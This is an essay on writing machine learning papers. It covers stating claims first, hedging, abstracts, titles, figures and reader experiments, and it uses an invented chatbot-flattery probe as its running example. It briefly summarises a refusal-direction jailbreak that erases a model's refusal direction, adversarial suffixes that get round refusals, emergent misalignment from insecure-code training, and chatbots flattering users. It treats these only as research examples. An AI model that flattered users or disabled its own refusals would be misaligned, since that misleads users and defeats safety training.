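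The checklist has limited force. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable about their own paper, and "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. An author who overclaims without knowing it will answer yes. NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) also tell reviewers to consider whether the claims are well supported. ICML's *Paper Writing Best Practices*, from another large conference, are closer to the procedure above. They say a paper should clearly state its claims, explain how the results substantiate them, and say what questions its experiments answer.

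*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) gives claims even more weight. Its *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions. The more important one is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and whether the paper communicates them clearly. If the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can run more experiments or scale back the claim. Reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't beat the best previous result.

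These rules would affect where the probe team submits. NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, but the finding must contradict a popular belief, and the paper must analyse why the method failed. Reporting only a drop from 82% to 61% would probably not qualify. At TMLR, the team could limit its claims to one probe and one chatbot. Reviewers would then judge whether the evidence supports those claims and whether other researchers could learn something from the result.

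### How often do the experiments support the claims?

Several groups tried in 2025 and 2026 to measure how well machine learning papers support their claims, but each measured something narrower than the share of claims that hold up.

Claims to have the best method are the easiest to count. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a classifier can learn it. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall, though 41 of them stated an exception. The one study that found no advantage over simple baselines was the only one with a protocol registered in advance. These claims can't all be true in any useful sense. According to the review, a method that ranks first in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it. These counts cover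 one small area of the field, and a single registered study is weak evidence about the effect of registration.

*Position* (Oh, 2026) examines what it means to rank first on a benchmark, which usually means having the best average score over many tasks. Oh compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards in pairs and applied three tests to each winner: whether its lead was large relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a few favourable tasks, up to a fifth of the total, were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one test. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a well-known language model benchmark to 75% on one forecasting benchmark.

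Oh acknowledges that the thresholds are a choice, and a model that fails a test may still have the best average. The study also examined leaderboards, not what authors wrote about them. It does count abstracts that mention "state-of-the-art", often more than 30% at major conferences, but some of those abstracts may be describing other people's models. Following Oh's advice requires no new experiments. Authors can write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report how often their method wins. The probe team could likewise report on how many of the ten new topics the judge beat the probe.

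Authors can also generalise to too broad a group of people or systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that evaluate AI systems, estimates that 52.5% of their conclusions are about "AI" in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A study can only test particular models, so a conclusion about AI in general is what Nanda calls a systematic claim. Some studies may have tested enough models to justify one, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many did.

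Liao and colleagues came closest to checking claims directly. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from them as supported, overstated, contradicted, or an interpretation that the results neither support nor refute. GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of these claims when it revised the paragraphs. Both students considered 20 of the 48 overstated or contradicted and 4 supported, and 15 more were interpretations. The researchers had mostly picked claims that the model had retracted, so the sample leans heavily towards doubtful ones and gives no rate for published papers. But many of the disputed claims were explanations of results, which suggests looking there for doubtful claims. The probe team's "the probe learned the topic" is also an explanation of this kind.

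Checking by hand is slow, and automatic checks aren't yet a safe replacement. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses language models to pick out claims in a paper's abstract and introduction, then scores how far they go beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. Its premise is that these claims are rarely false outright but often overstated. That is plausible, but Liao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about using a language model to measure overstatement. They had one judge 482 claims using only a summary of each paper's methods and results. When two other PhD students checked a sample, they agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled supported and on none of the 12 it had labelled overstated.

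Running the experiments again would be a more direct test, but it often isn't possible. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that try to reproduce results, sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found 620 eligible after removing those without experiments and those whose materials could not be verified or obtained. *FactReview* tested 28 papers that came with code. Even after repairs, it completed an experiment for only 14 and got valid evidence on at least one claim for 8. The other 20 papers may well be right, but a reader who doubts them can't check by running the code.

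## What belongs in the title, abstract, introduction and first figure?

Most readers don't get past the first page or two, so a team that has reduced its project to one or two claims has to fit them there. The advisers agree on most of what to include but not on the order.

### Plans for an abstract

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* by Nanda, *How to Write ML Papers* by Farquhar, and the essay by Carlini describe an abstract sentence by sentence. Carlini gives two patterns for one, drawn from some of his own most important papers.

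| Sentence | Nanda | Farquhar | Carlini, usual pattern | Carlini, short pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something uncontroversial that shows which part of the field this is | What the authors achieved | The topic | The new result |
| 2 | What is unknown or unsolved | Why the result is hard and important | The problem | The evidence, such as a method or data |
| 3 | The main contribution and why it is exciting | How they did it | The results or the method | The impact |
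| 4 | Optional detail on what the claim means | The evidence, with the most remarkable number | Whichever of results and method is still missing | |
| 5 | Evidence or a further claim, one idea per sentence | More evidence | Why the work matters | |
| Last | Why it matters, and how strong the evidence is | | | |

Farquhar also recommends Jakob Foerster's guide, *How to ML Paper*. In Foerster's guide, the abstract explains what the researchers are trying to do and why it is relevant, why it is hard, how they solve it, and how they checked the solution. Farquhar's plan has nearly the same parts but puts the achievement first.

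The invented probe team, whose flattery probe fails on new topics where a language-model judge does not, could use any of these.

- In Nanda's order: "Chatbots often flatter their users instead of giving an honest opinion. Developers could watch for this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a chatbot's internal activations, but it is unclear whether a probe works on topics outside its training data. We show that a flattery probe fails on new topics where a simple judge does not. The judge is a second language model that reads an answer and decides whether it flatters the user. The probe's accuracy falls from 82% on its training topics to 61% on new ones, and guessing would score 50%. The judge scores 78% on the new topics. We tested one probe on one chatbot, so developers should take this as a reason to check their own probes."
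- In Farquhar's order: "We show that a probe for detecting flattery in a chatbot's answers fails on new topics, where a simple language-model judge does not. Real users raise topics that no training set covers, and a test on familiar topics hides the problem. We compared the probe and the judge on 2,000 answers from one chatbot, half of them on topics outside the probe's training data. The probe's accuracy fell from 82% on familiar topics to 61% on new ones. The judge scored 78% on the new ones."
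- In Carlini's short order: "A flattery probe that scores 82% on its training topics scores 61% on new ones, where a language-model judge scores 78%. We tested both on 2,000 answers from one chatbot. Developers should check such probes on unfamiliar topics before relying on them."

Nanda's version suits readers who don't know what the paper is about. They learn what a probe is before learning that one failed, but experts have to read 42 words of familiar material before reaching the result. An abstract in this order isn't strictly claim-first, though it delays the claim by only about ten seconds.

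Farquhar's version suits specialists who are deciding whether to read on, and people who read the paper two years ago and want to remember what was in it. He also wants casual readers to get most of the insight from the abstract, but his order serves them less well because the first sentence mentions probes with little explanation. The team could describe the probe in that sentence, but this would make it long, and Farquhar prefers two short sentences.

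Carlini uses his short pattern when the topic is so broad that nobody needs it introduced, or when the paper is for a very specific audience. He tells authors to write for one particular reader. He usually picks himself six months earlier, when he knew the field but hadn't had the idea yet. ICML reminds authors that reviewers are readers too, and that their job is to model the typical reader of a paper in the field. A specialised abstract can therefore be a problem if the reviewer works on something else.

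Maddison, who adapted Foerster's guide, argues that a conventional order helps skimming readers find the key parts, and he advises junior researchers to stick to it. Advisers disagree on how long the abstract should be. Farquhar's plan has five sentences, while *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* favours longer abstracts that describe the results, because most people will read nothing else.

### Should an abstract hedge?

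Carlini tells authors to state the clean but true version of their result in the abstract, without hedging, because everyone knows they have only a few sentences. Nanda considers "there is suggestive evidence that" a perfectly good kind of claim. He also suggests using the end of the abstract to tell readers how far to trust the work, with phrases from "a preliminary step towards" to "provides compelling evidence that".

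Nanda and Carlini disagree less than this suggests. Nanda accepts that the sentence stating the main contribution will lose nuance, and Carlini's "but true" rules out exaggeration. Both would probably let the probe team write that a flattery probe fails on new topics.

Carlini and Nanda would differ over the team's explanation that the probe learned the topics instead of flattery. The evidence for this is only suggestive, so the team can't accurately state it without a qualifier. By Carlini's rule, the team should run the experiment that settles the matter or leave the explanation out of the abstract. By Nanda's rule, the team can include it if they call the evidence "suggestive".

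One way to decide whether a qualifier should stay is to delete it and see whether the sentence becomes false or misleading. "A flattery probe may fail on some new topics" is still true without "may" and "some", because the team measured the failure, so those words can go. Without "suggestive evidence that", the explanation becomes a claim the team can't support, so the phrase has to stay if the sentence is kept. "On one chatbot" also has to stay, since readers would otherwise assume a wider test. Most of the qualifications that language models added in the study by Liao and colleagues could presumably be deleted by this standard.

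Carlini's reason for not hedging also depends on who is reading. Researchers who read abstracts every day know how little room they have, but safety papers also reach journalists and officials, who may repeat an abstract's boldest sentence without its conditions. Foerster gives a more self-interested reason for caution, that an overly broad claim makes a paper needlessly easy to attack.

Farquhar allows an introduction to be "a little boosterish", within limits, and says the discussion section is the place to be honest about what doesn't quite work. This is risky if most readers never reach the discussion, but he reduces the risk by also asking that the introduction tell readers how seriously to take the main claims. Nanda prefers to see limitations up front, but isn't sure whether that makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

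### A 2024 abstract, sentence by sentence

Nanda's worked example is the abstract of a paper he co-wrote, and he explains the purpose of each sentence. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. Later work has qualified the finding, but the abstract is still a good example of the form.

A direction is a fixed pattern in a model's activations. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model and r is the pattern scaled to length one, the amount of r in x is the dot product x·r. Erasing the direction means replacing x with x − (x·r)r, and adding it means replacing x with x + cr for some amount c.

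The table applies Nanda's general plan to the abstract's nine sentences.

| Sentence, paraphrased | Job in the plan | Numbers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models learn to obey harmless requests and refuse harmful ones | Context | None | None needed |
| Refusal is widespread, but its mechanisms are poorly understood | Need | None | None needed |
| Refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace | Main contribution | 13 models, of up to 72 billion parameters | Popular open-source chat models |
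| In each model, erasing one direction stops refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones | Detail and evidence | None | These two kinds of instruction |
| A new jailbreak (a way round a model's safety training) disables refusal with minimal effect on other abilities | Further claim | None, even for "minimal" | Needs access to the model's internals |
| The jailbreak is simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning | Comparison with a baseline | None | Compared only with fine-tuning |
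| The authors analyse how adversarial suffixes (odd strings added to a request to get round a refusal) suppress the direction | Further claim, half stated | None | None |
| Current safety training is brittle | Importance | None | Current methods |
| Understanding a model's internals can lead to practical ways of controlling it | Wider importance | None | "Can", so one example is enough |

The claim comes after 37 words, and each sentence has one idea. "Mediated" is a strong word because it means the direction causes refusals and doesn't merely accompany them. The sentence about erasing and adding the direction supports that causal claim. If erasing the direction stops refusals, the models need it to refuse, and if adding it produces refusals, it is enough by itself.

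Mentioning the 13 models also helps to show what is new. Nanda explains that researchers already knew that models represent some concepts as directions, and that others had looked for a refusal direction with less convincing results. His team therefore had to make a stronger case, partly by testing more models. Researchers also knew that fine-tuning could cheaply jailbreak a model, which is why the comparison with fine-tuning deserves a sentence.

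The abstract gives two numbers for how widely the team tested but none for the size of the effect, so a reader can't tell whether erasing the direction cut refusals to 1% or to 20%, or how much ability a model loses to the jailbreak. Two more numbers would have fixed this. The sentence on adversarial suffixes is the weakest because it mostly describes an analysis rather than a result. The sentence with the main contribution refers to "refusal" in general, although the evidence that follows concerns harmful and harmless instructions.

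### A 2026 abstract that disputes it

Two years later, Hawasly, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026) addressed that gap in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, presenting the dispute in only two sentences.

The opening sentence describes the earlier finding and its practical uses. It contains no number, and the verb "argues" shows that the claim is other people's. It gives readers who have never heard of the single direction just enough context to follow what comes next.

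The next sentence states the paper's own claim, that the earlier account is incomplete because different kinds of refusal correspond to "geometrically distinct directions". It also gives the number of categories of refusal and non-compliance studied, which is eleven, and the claim is limited to those categories. They include safety, requests that are incomplete or that the model can't support, and over-refusal, which is refusing something harmless.

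Eleven again measures how widely the authors looked. These two sentences omit how many models they tested and how different the directions are. The usual measure of difference is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 and a pair with a cosine of 0.1 both count as distinct, but the directions in the first pair are nearly identical.

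Even a good figure would need a baseline. If a team estimates the direction for a single category twice, from two different halves of its examples, the two estimates will not match exactly. Readers need to know that the gap between categories is clearly larger than the gap between these two estimates.

Both papers can be right, because one direction could control whether a model refuses harmful instructions even if the model uses a different one to decline unanswerable questions. If the 2024 team had written "refusal of harmful requests" in its main sentence, the sentence would have been three words longer and left less to dispute.

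### Titles

Each of these titles contains the paper's claim. Someone who reads only the titles learns that one team traced refusal to a single direction in 2024, and that in 2026 another team thought this was too simple.

Carlini thinks that the title of a good paper hardly matters as long as it is accurate and the right researchers come across the paper. Bau Lab's *Week 11*, from a course on interpretability, disagrees because the title is the first and sometimes the only thing people see. Its example is a paper called "Shiftable Multiscale Transforms", which it says should have been called "What's Wrong with Wavelets?" The question is livelier and makes people curious, but it doesn't tell them the answer, so it works only on those who then open the paper.

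"A flattery probe fails on new topics" would be a good title for the probe team's paper because it is short, clear and matches the evidence. "Flattery probes fail on new topics" is just as short, but it makes a claim about flattery probes in general, and the team tested only one.

### The introduction

Foerster calls the introduction a longer version of the abstract, and Nanda wants it to be a self-contained summary of the paper. Nanda recommends one paragraph each for the context, the technical background, the main claim, the most important evidence for it and what readers should conclude, with extra paragraphs if there are more claims. Farquhar recommends starting with the achievement, as he does for the abstract, then describing the approach and the evidence in two to four sentences each. Nanda and Farquhar both end the introduction with a bulleted list of contributions.

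Farquhar and Nanda also differ on how to open the introduction. Farquhar dislikes first paragraphs about how important language models are. He loses interest and skips ahead, so he may miss something important there. Nanda wants context first, by which he means the particular question and why it matters, with citations to show that other people have tried to answer it. The probe team can satisfy both by opening with "Developers want to catch a chatbot that praises bad business plans before its users invest in them".

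Farquhar also asks authors to warn readers about useful evidence that the paper doesn't include. For the probe team, this means a sentence saying it didn't test other chatbots, so that specialists don't search the paper for those results.

Authors also use the introduction to separate their own work from other people's. Nanda gives the example of his paper on a model trained on the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had used non-linear probes to show that the model tracked the state of the board internally. Nanda showed that linear probes could read the board state too, which was interesting, but he had to take care not to claim credit for the original discovery. He says the same paper can come across as arrogant or as a modest advance, depending on what its authors present as new. Farquhar has often read papers that misrepresented earlier work even though they were good enough without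 doing so.

An introduction needs more room the further its claim is from what readers already believe. Farquhar wants about a page, and at most a page and a half. Carlini sets a limit of two pages but broke it in a 2020 paper on stealing the weights of a neural network. He submitted it to Crypto, a cryptography conference that rarely accepts machine learning papers, and used three pages to persuade cryptographers that the problem was really one of their own. He considers those the most important pages of the paper.

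A small example can save some of that space. Bau Lab recommends showing a toy case, such as a single prompt, early in the paper, before the full method. The probe team could show the probe catching a flattering answer about a restaurant menu and missing one about a tax return.

The list of contributions works best when each item points to the place that supports it:

- Our flattery probe scores 82% on its training topics but 61% on new ones (Section 3, Figure 1).
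- A language-model judge scores 78% on the same new topics (Section 4, Figure 1).
- We release labelled answers on twenty topics (Appendix A).

Nanda wants a list that lets readers decide at a glance whether they are impressed. If each item has a pointer to its evidence, a reader who isn't impressed can go straight to that evidence. The team also finds out which items lack support when it adds the pointers. The pointers largely replace the outline of sections that many authors put at the end of an introduction and that Bau Lab treats as optional.

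### Figure 1

Farquhar says many readers skip all the writing and go straight to Figure 1, so he wants it to convey whatever is most important. In a two-column layout, he would almost always put it at the top right of the first page, across from the abstract. In a single column, he would put it at the top of the second page. Foerster awards "extra points" for getting it onto the first page.

Nanda asks authors to choose the figure by deciding exactly what they want someone to take away from it, rather than by feeding an experiment's numbers into standard plotting software. The figure may be a graph of the main result, several key graphs combined, or a diagram that explains an idea.

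His examples include a paper on how language models represent space and time. Its lead figure shows colour-coded maps of the world and the United States, built from a model's internal representations, with three charts of dates underneath. Another is a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The figure shows the insecure code and the harmful answers together, so readers can see what is strange about the finding before they read any numbers.

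The probe team's claim is a comparison of four accuracies, so the first figure can be a chart with four bars. A diagram of the probe would waste the best position in the paper, because the readers most likely to care already know what a probe is. If the team had invented a new kind of detector, a diagram might be better.

The figure's design should then direct attention to the claim. Nanda suggests making the important line dark and the others pale, or annotating the graph. For example, a line marking the year the vaccine arrived turns a heatmap of measles cases by year into an argument about vaccination. He also warns against relying on red and green to convey the message, since he says 4% of people are red-green colourblind. Farquhar prefers figures that still work in black and white, which solves the same problem.

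### Captions that state the takeaway

Carlini wants every figure to make sense to someone who hasn't read the text, and describes a paper whose figures present, in order, the problem, the algorithm, the details of the method, and the results. He considers a figure too complicated if he can't explain it in its caption or give its takeaway in one sentence. Bau Lab also wants the figures and captions alone to tell the main story. Nanda has the same aim, though he calls it ambitious, and he is more willing than Carlini to put a lot of information in one graph.

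The probe team's caption could open with the takeaway: "Figure 1. A flattery probe fails on new topics, but a language-model judge does not. Bars show accuracy on 1,000 answers from one chatbot. Half the answers are flattering, so guessing scores 50% (dashed line). Error bars show one standard error." Readers who skim get the claim from the first sentence, and the rest gives sceptical readers what they need to check it. A caption like "Accuracy of the probe and the judge on familiar and new topics" would only repeat the axis labels.

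A caption like this shapes what readers see in the figure, so it has to be right. Carlini's example of a good one is "Our method performs 3% better than all prior methods". If a team used that wording for the probe's lead over the judge on familiar topics, 82% against 79%, the "3%" would be ambiguous, because the lead is 3 percentage points but about 3.8% in relative terms. The wording would also leave out that the gap was small enough to be partly chance. "82% against 79%, within about two standard errors" takes no more room and is harder to misread.

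Outright mistakes are common too. Farquhar says he very often reviews papers whose text clearly misdescribes their graphs. This is worse in a caption, because a reader who skips the text has no other description to check against the figure. One likely cause is that authors rerun an experiment and update the figure but not the sentence describing it. They can catch this by asking a colleague to describe the chart with the caption covered, then comparing that description with the caption. They should also copy every number in the caption from the data behind the final plot, not from an earlier draft.

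### The summary that opens a forum post

Forum posts have no required abstract, but many authors open with a summary that does the same job, under a heading such as "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) or "Executive summary". The same advice applies, with fewer constraints on the form. The probe team could write:

- A flattery probe that scored 82% on its training topics scored 61% on new ones. Resetting its cut-off only brought it back to 66%.
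- A language model that simply read the answers and judged them scored 78% on the new topics.
- We tried one kind of probe on one chatbot. We haven't tried a wider range of training topics, which might fix the problem.
- If you plan to use a flattery probe, test it first on topics you left out of its training.

Bullets separate the findings from the limits and the advice, which most conference abstracts run together in one dense paragraph. The team can also mention an obvious experiment it hasn't done, so the first commenters don't have to ask about it.

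The refusal team previewed its paper in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Like the paper's abstract, the post's executive summary begins with two sentences of context, but the second gives an example in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the model apologises and declines. The claim comes next. The summary omits the abstract's sentence about poorly understood mechanisms and uses the plainer "a single direction" instead of "a one-dimensional subspace".

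Above the summary, though, they put a credit to their mentoring programme, a note about the forthcoming paper, thanks to colleagues and a later update. These are useful to some readers, but they could have gone at the end, because a new reader has to get past them to reach the finding.

Nanda opens *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* with a summary that takes about three minutes of the post's 65-minute narration. The first bullet contains his main point, that the essence of a paper is its narrative. Eighteen more bullets follow, which is a lot given his estimate that readers will remember a few sentences.

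## Do experiments on readers show that stating the claim first helps?

Experiments on readers support claim-first structure only indirectly. A direct test would give two groups the same write-up, with the claim at the start for one group and near the end for the other, and compare what they understood. Experiments on slides, papers and summaries have mostly changed several things at once, such as the wording, pictures and layout, so they test whether a clearer document helps but can't isolate the effect of the claim's position. Other experiments measure whether a prominent claim makes readers more confident than they should be.

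### Slides headed by a claim

A slide's heading can name a topic or state a claim. PowerPoint's default layout encourages a short topic phrase above a list of bullet points. The assertion-evidence layout instead has a full sentence stating the slide's main point, above a graph, diagram or picture that supports it. If the invented probe team used this layout, the heading "Results on new topics" would become "The probe's accuracy falls from 82% to 61% on new topics", above a chart of the accuracies.

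Garner and Alley (2013), in *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension*, randomly assigned 110 engineering students to watch one of two versions of an eight-minute talk on how an MRI scanner detects tumours. Both versions had 11 slides and the same recorded narration. Fifty-nine students saw assertion-evidence slides and 51 saw topic headings with bullet points. Straight afterwards, the students wrote an essay explaining the process and answered multiple-choice questions. About a week later, they took an unexpected second test. The markers didn't know which version each student had seen.

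| Average result | Topic headings | Sentence headings |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, out of 15 | 6.73 | 9.39 |
| Misconceptions in the essay | 1.54 | 0.98 |
| Multiple-choice questions on facts, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.80 |
| Multiple-choice questions needing inference, out of 2 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| Later test, out of 10 | 5.52 | 7.77 |

Researchers usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Garner and Alley give a d of 0.81 for the essay, but the averages and standard deviations they report imply about 0.7. Even at 0.7, the average student who saw sentence headings did better than roughly three quarters of the students who saw topic headings. On the later test d was 0.89, though 15 of the 110 students didn't take it. These are large effects for a change of slides, and they appeared in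 tasks where students had to connect one step of the process to the next. Both groups recalled isolated facts about equally well.

The headings may not have caused the difference, because the two sets of slides differed in other ways. Slides with topic headings averaged 41.5 words, about twice as many as the assertion-evidence slides. A relevant graphic appeared on 64% of the topic-heading slides and on every assertion-evidence slide. On eight of the assertion-evidence slides, parts of the graphic appeared just as the narrator mentioned them. Garner and Alley made all these changes to test several principles of learning together, so their result is good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any one part of it.

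The narration also followed the same order in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether a talk should begin with its conclusion. At most, it suggests that an audience follows an explanation better when its point is on the screen throughout. The better slides followed criteria from a book on presentations that Alley wrote, so a replication by someone with no stake in the method would be very useful.

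*Assertion-Evidence Slides Appear to Lead to Better Comprehension and Recall* describes an earlier comparison by the same research group, with 111 participants and a shorter talk on the same subject, and its title gives the conclusion. Another of the group's experiments gives a reason to doubt that the heading matters most. According to the full title of *High Quality Visual Evidence on Presentation Slides* (2012), such evidence may offset the negative effects of redundant text and phrase headings. If so, a team with a clear chart would lose little by heading the slide "Results", and a team that replaced its headings but kept its bullet points might gain little.

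Garner and Alley also describe a study by Issa and colleagues in which medical students attended a lecture on shock. Students scored higher when the lecturer's slides had sentence headings, arrows pointing to the important parts of each picture, and less text. The study took place in a real course, so it was more realistic than a recorded talk, but it too changed several things at once.

Writing a sentence heading may also help the person who writes it. In *Slide Structure Can Influence the Presenter's Understanding*, 59 participants made assertion-evidence slides and 61 others chose their own structure, which was topics and subtopics for more than 80% of them. On an unannounced test of the content within a day, the assertion-evidence group did better, and the difference was statistically significant. The experiment tested the presenters' understanding rather than the audience's, so it is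 more relevant to drafting claims than to where to put them.

### Papers that editors made clearer

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, tested whole research papers on experts, rather than short slides on novice students. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities and had two professional editors spend a total of about six hours on each. One editor improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other then polished the sentences. The PhD students checked that the editors hadn't changed the meaning.

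Thirty economists then each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited version. Nobody saw both versions of a paper, and the economists didn't know that any had been edited. When asked at the end to guess what the study was about, only six said writing. Eighteen other people, all professional writers or editors, judged the writing itself.

The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the key message easier to find by about the same amount. The economists rated the edited papers' overall quality 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose from about 59% to 67%, an increase of 8 percentage points with an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 14. They also considered the edited papers slightly more likely to appear in a good journal.

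The median economist spent four and a half minutes on each paper. The instructions suggested reading the abstract and introduction and skimming the rest, so the study closely matches how many people first read a paper. It can't show whether editing matters to someone who spends a day on a paper.

Some of the editing resembled claim-first advice. The editors' guideline, which drew partly on Cochrane's writing tips, required every abstract to include the main findings and told editors to start the results section with the main results. But it kept closer to the conventional order for introductions, which were supposed to give the motivation, then what the paper does, then the results. It recommended "The effect of peer gender on educational outcomes" over "Main Results" as a table title, but the recommended title still names a topic rather than stating a finding. The editors also shortened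 sentences, replaced difficult words, removed needless hedges and corrected mistakes. The experiment therefore tested clarity in general, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moving the findings forward.

The research in the two versions was identical, yet the economists thought the edited research was better. The edited text may have let them see merits that the original had hidden, or they may have confused good prose with good research. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no independent measure of how good each paper was. Asking economists to find a mistake in each paper would have been more informative.

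Feld and colleagues conclude that editing helps most when the original is poorly written. In the writing experts' overall ratings, editing improved the poorly written half of the papers by 1.04 standard deviations and the rest by 0.17. The economists' ratings show a similar pattern (0.29 against 0.12), but that difference could easily be chance. Two of the three authors worked for the consultancy that did the editing, which sells this kind of service. However, they registered the design and sample size in advance, which limits how much an interest in the outcome could have affected the analysis.

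Feld and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. Freeling and colleagues improved the writing of abstracts in health science, physics and politics. Undergraduates found the new versions more readable, understood them better and had more confidence in their understanding. In 1980, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics rated the clearer versions less favourably. Feld and colleagues give several good reasons to prefer their own result, including that they tested more papers, that they used professional editors and that plain-language rules have spread since 1980. Still, Armstrong's result suggests that academics have not always rewarded clarity.

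### A federal agency where a clearer style made no measurable difference

Military and government offices often tell staff to put the main point of a memo first. *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making* (Suchan, 1998) compared reports in a "high-impact" style with reports in the bureaucratic style that was normal at a medium-sized US federal agency. Readers of the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions.

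Suchan looked for the explanation in the organisation, including how employees saw their role, what they expected a report to look like, and which kinds of language the agency considered normal. People who have read hundreds of reports in one format may already know where to find what they need, so a better format might help them little at first. Maddison similarly argues that a conventional order helps readers skim machine learning papers. If familiarity matters in this way, a claim-first write-up would work better in a community that expects one.

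This experiment compared two whole styles, so like the editing study it tests clarity and can't isolate the effect of order. Decisions are also harder to improve than comprehension, because they also depend on the reader's judgement and incentives. Readers may have understood the better reports faster even though the experiment found no effect on their decisions.

### Leaving out the conclusion

Medical researchers have come closer to testing the effect of the claim itself, by removing it. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence and is unrelated to the economist of that name, adds an abstract for specialists and a plain-language summary to each review. Both normally include the authors' conclusions.

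*Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* (Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 813 midwifery students read summaries of two reviews, one with clear findings and one with uncertain findings. Each student was randomly assigned either the abstract or the plain-language summary, with or without the authors' conclusions. The students then chose which of six statements described the main finding. The options ranged from "clearly beneficial" to too little evidence to say, and one was that they hadn't understood.

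| Share of students who chose the right statement | With conclusions | Without conclusions | Difference and its 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with clear findings | 63.3% | 60.5% | 2.8 points (−3.9 to 9.5) |
| Review with uncertain findings | 44.7% | 37.3% | 7.3 points (0.6 to 14.1) |

Stating the conclusion made no detectable difference when the findings were clear, but it helped somewhat when they were uncertain. Readers did worst with the plain-language summary of the uncertain review when it left out the conclusions, and only 32.5% of them chose correctly. A plausible explanation is that readers can work out a clear result from the numbers, but find it harder to tell "this doesn't work" from "nobody knows yet".

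The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The researchers made four main comparisons, because they also compared abstracts with plain-language summaries, and only this one was significant (p = 0.03). If there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%, assuming the comparisons were independent. Nanda would want stronger evidence. Even with the conclusions, more than half the students misread the uncertain review.

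Alderdice and colleagues varied whether a summary included its claim, not where the claim appeared. Their result is still useful to authors, particularly those reporting negative or mixed findings. If the probe team couldn't tell whether its probe beat the judge on familiar topics, it should write "we can't tell which is more accurate on familiar topics", because readers who see only 82% against 79% may conclude that the probe won.

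### Abstracts with labelled parts

Haynes and colleagues proposed structured abstracts in 1987 to help readers find and judge articles quickly, and medical journals adopted them soon after. *Structure formats of randomised controlled trial abstracts* lists eight headings in the original version: objective, design, setting, patients or participants, interventions, main outcome measures, results and conclusions.

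Several medical sources report that structured abstracts work better than ordinary paragraphs. The guidance in *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, a widely used standard, says they give readers more complete information and make it easier to find. *Interactive Visual Displays for Interpreting the Results of Clinical Trials* adds that readers prefer them and that they are easier to search and review. Both documents summarise other people's studies, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment reported in full.

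If structured abstracts do help, they complicate the advice to state the claim first, because the original format puts the conclusions last. The heading lets readers go straight to the conclusions, so labels may provide some of the benefit of putting the claim early in an unlabelled paragraph. The probe team could use both methods in a forum post, with the finding at the top and labels such as "What we tested" and "What we didn't test" further down.

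A structured abstract is also only a few hundred words long, so its conclusion is still on the first page even though it comes last. The format doesn't justify leaving a paper's result until page eight.

### Does a prominent claim persuade readers who should doubt it?

If putting a claim first makes it easier to understand, it might also make it easier to believe, whether or not it is true. Many medical journals ban titles that state a result for this reason. Under their rules, the probe team would have to replace "A flattery probe fails on new topics" with something like "Accuracy of a flattery probe on familiar and new topics". Other journals encourage titles that state a result, and a few require them.

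Wager, Altman and colleagues (2016), in *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?*, tested the fear behind the bans on declarative titles. They cite Kahneman's observation that repetition makes people believe false statements, because familiarity is hard to distinguish from truth. A title that states the result adds a repetition, which readers see before they can assess the study.

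The 144 participants were doctors and senior medical or dental students. Each read two short abstracts about Anticox, an invented treatment for an invented disease called Green's syndrome. The first abstract, which was the same for everyone, described ten patients with no comparison group. The second described a randomised trial with 48 patients. Half the participants saw it under a title stating that Anticox reduces pain, and the other half saw it under a title stating only that the trial compared Anticox with a placebo. After each abstract, the participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how far they agreed that Anticox was effective.

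Agreement after the second abstract averaged 73.2 with the result in the title and 74.2 without it. The researchers had planned to compare how much each group's agreement rose between the two abstracts. It rose by 32.6 points with the result in the title and 39.8 without it, the opposite of what they had expected. But the group that saw the result in the title had already rated the first abstract higher, before the two groups had read anything different. Adjusting for this shrank the gap to 2.4 points, with a plausible range from the title lowering agreement by 8.5 points to raising it by 3.6.

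This is the cleanest comparison in this area because only the title changed. It also comes close to testing position, since one group read the claim before the methods and the other didn't. But Wager and colleagues measured belief, not understanding, so their results don't show whether the title helped anyone follow the abstract. Both groups read the same abstract, so readers of the neutral title would have learned the result a few seconds later.

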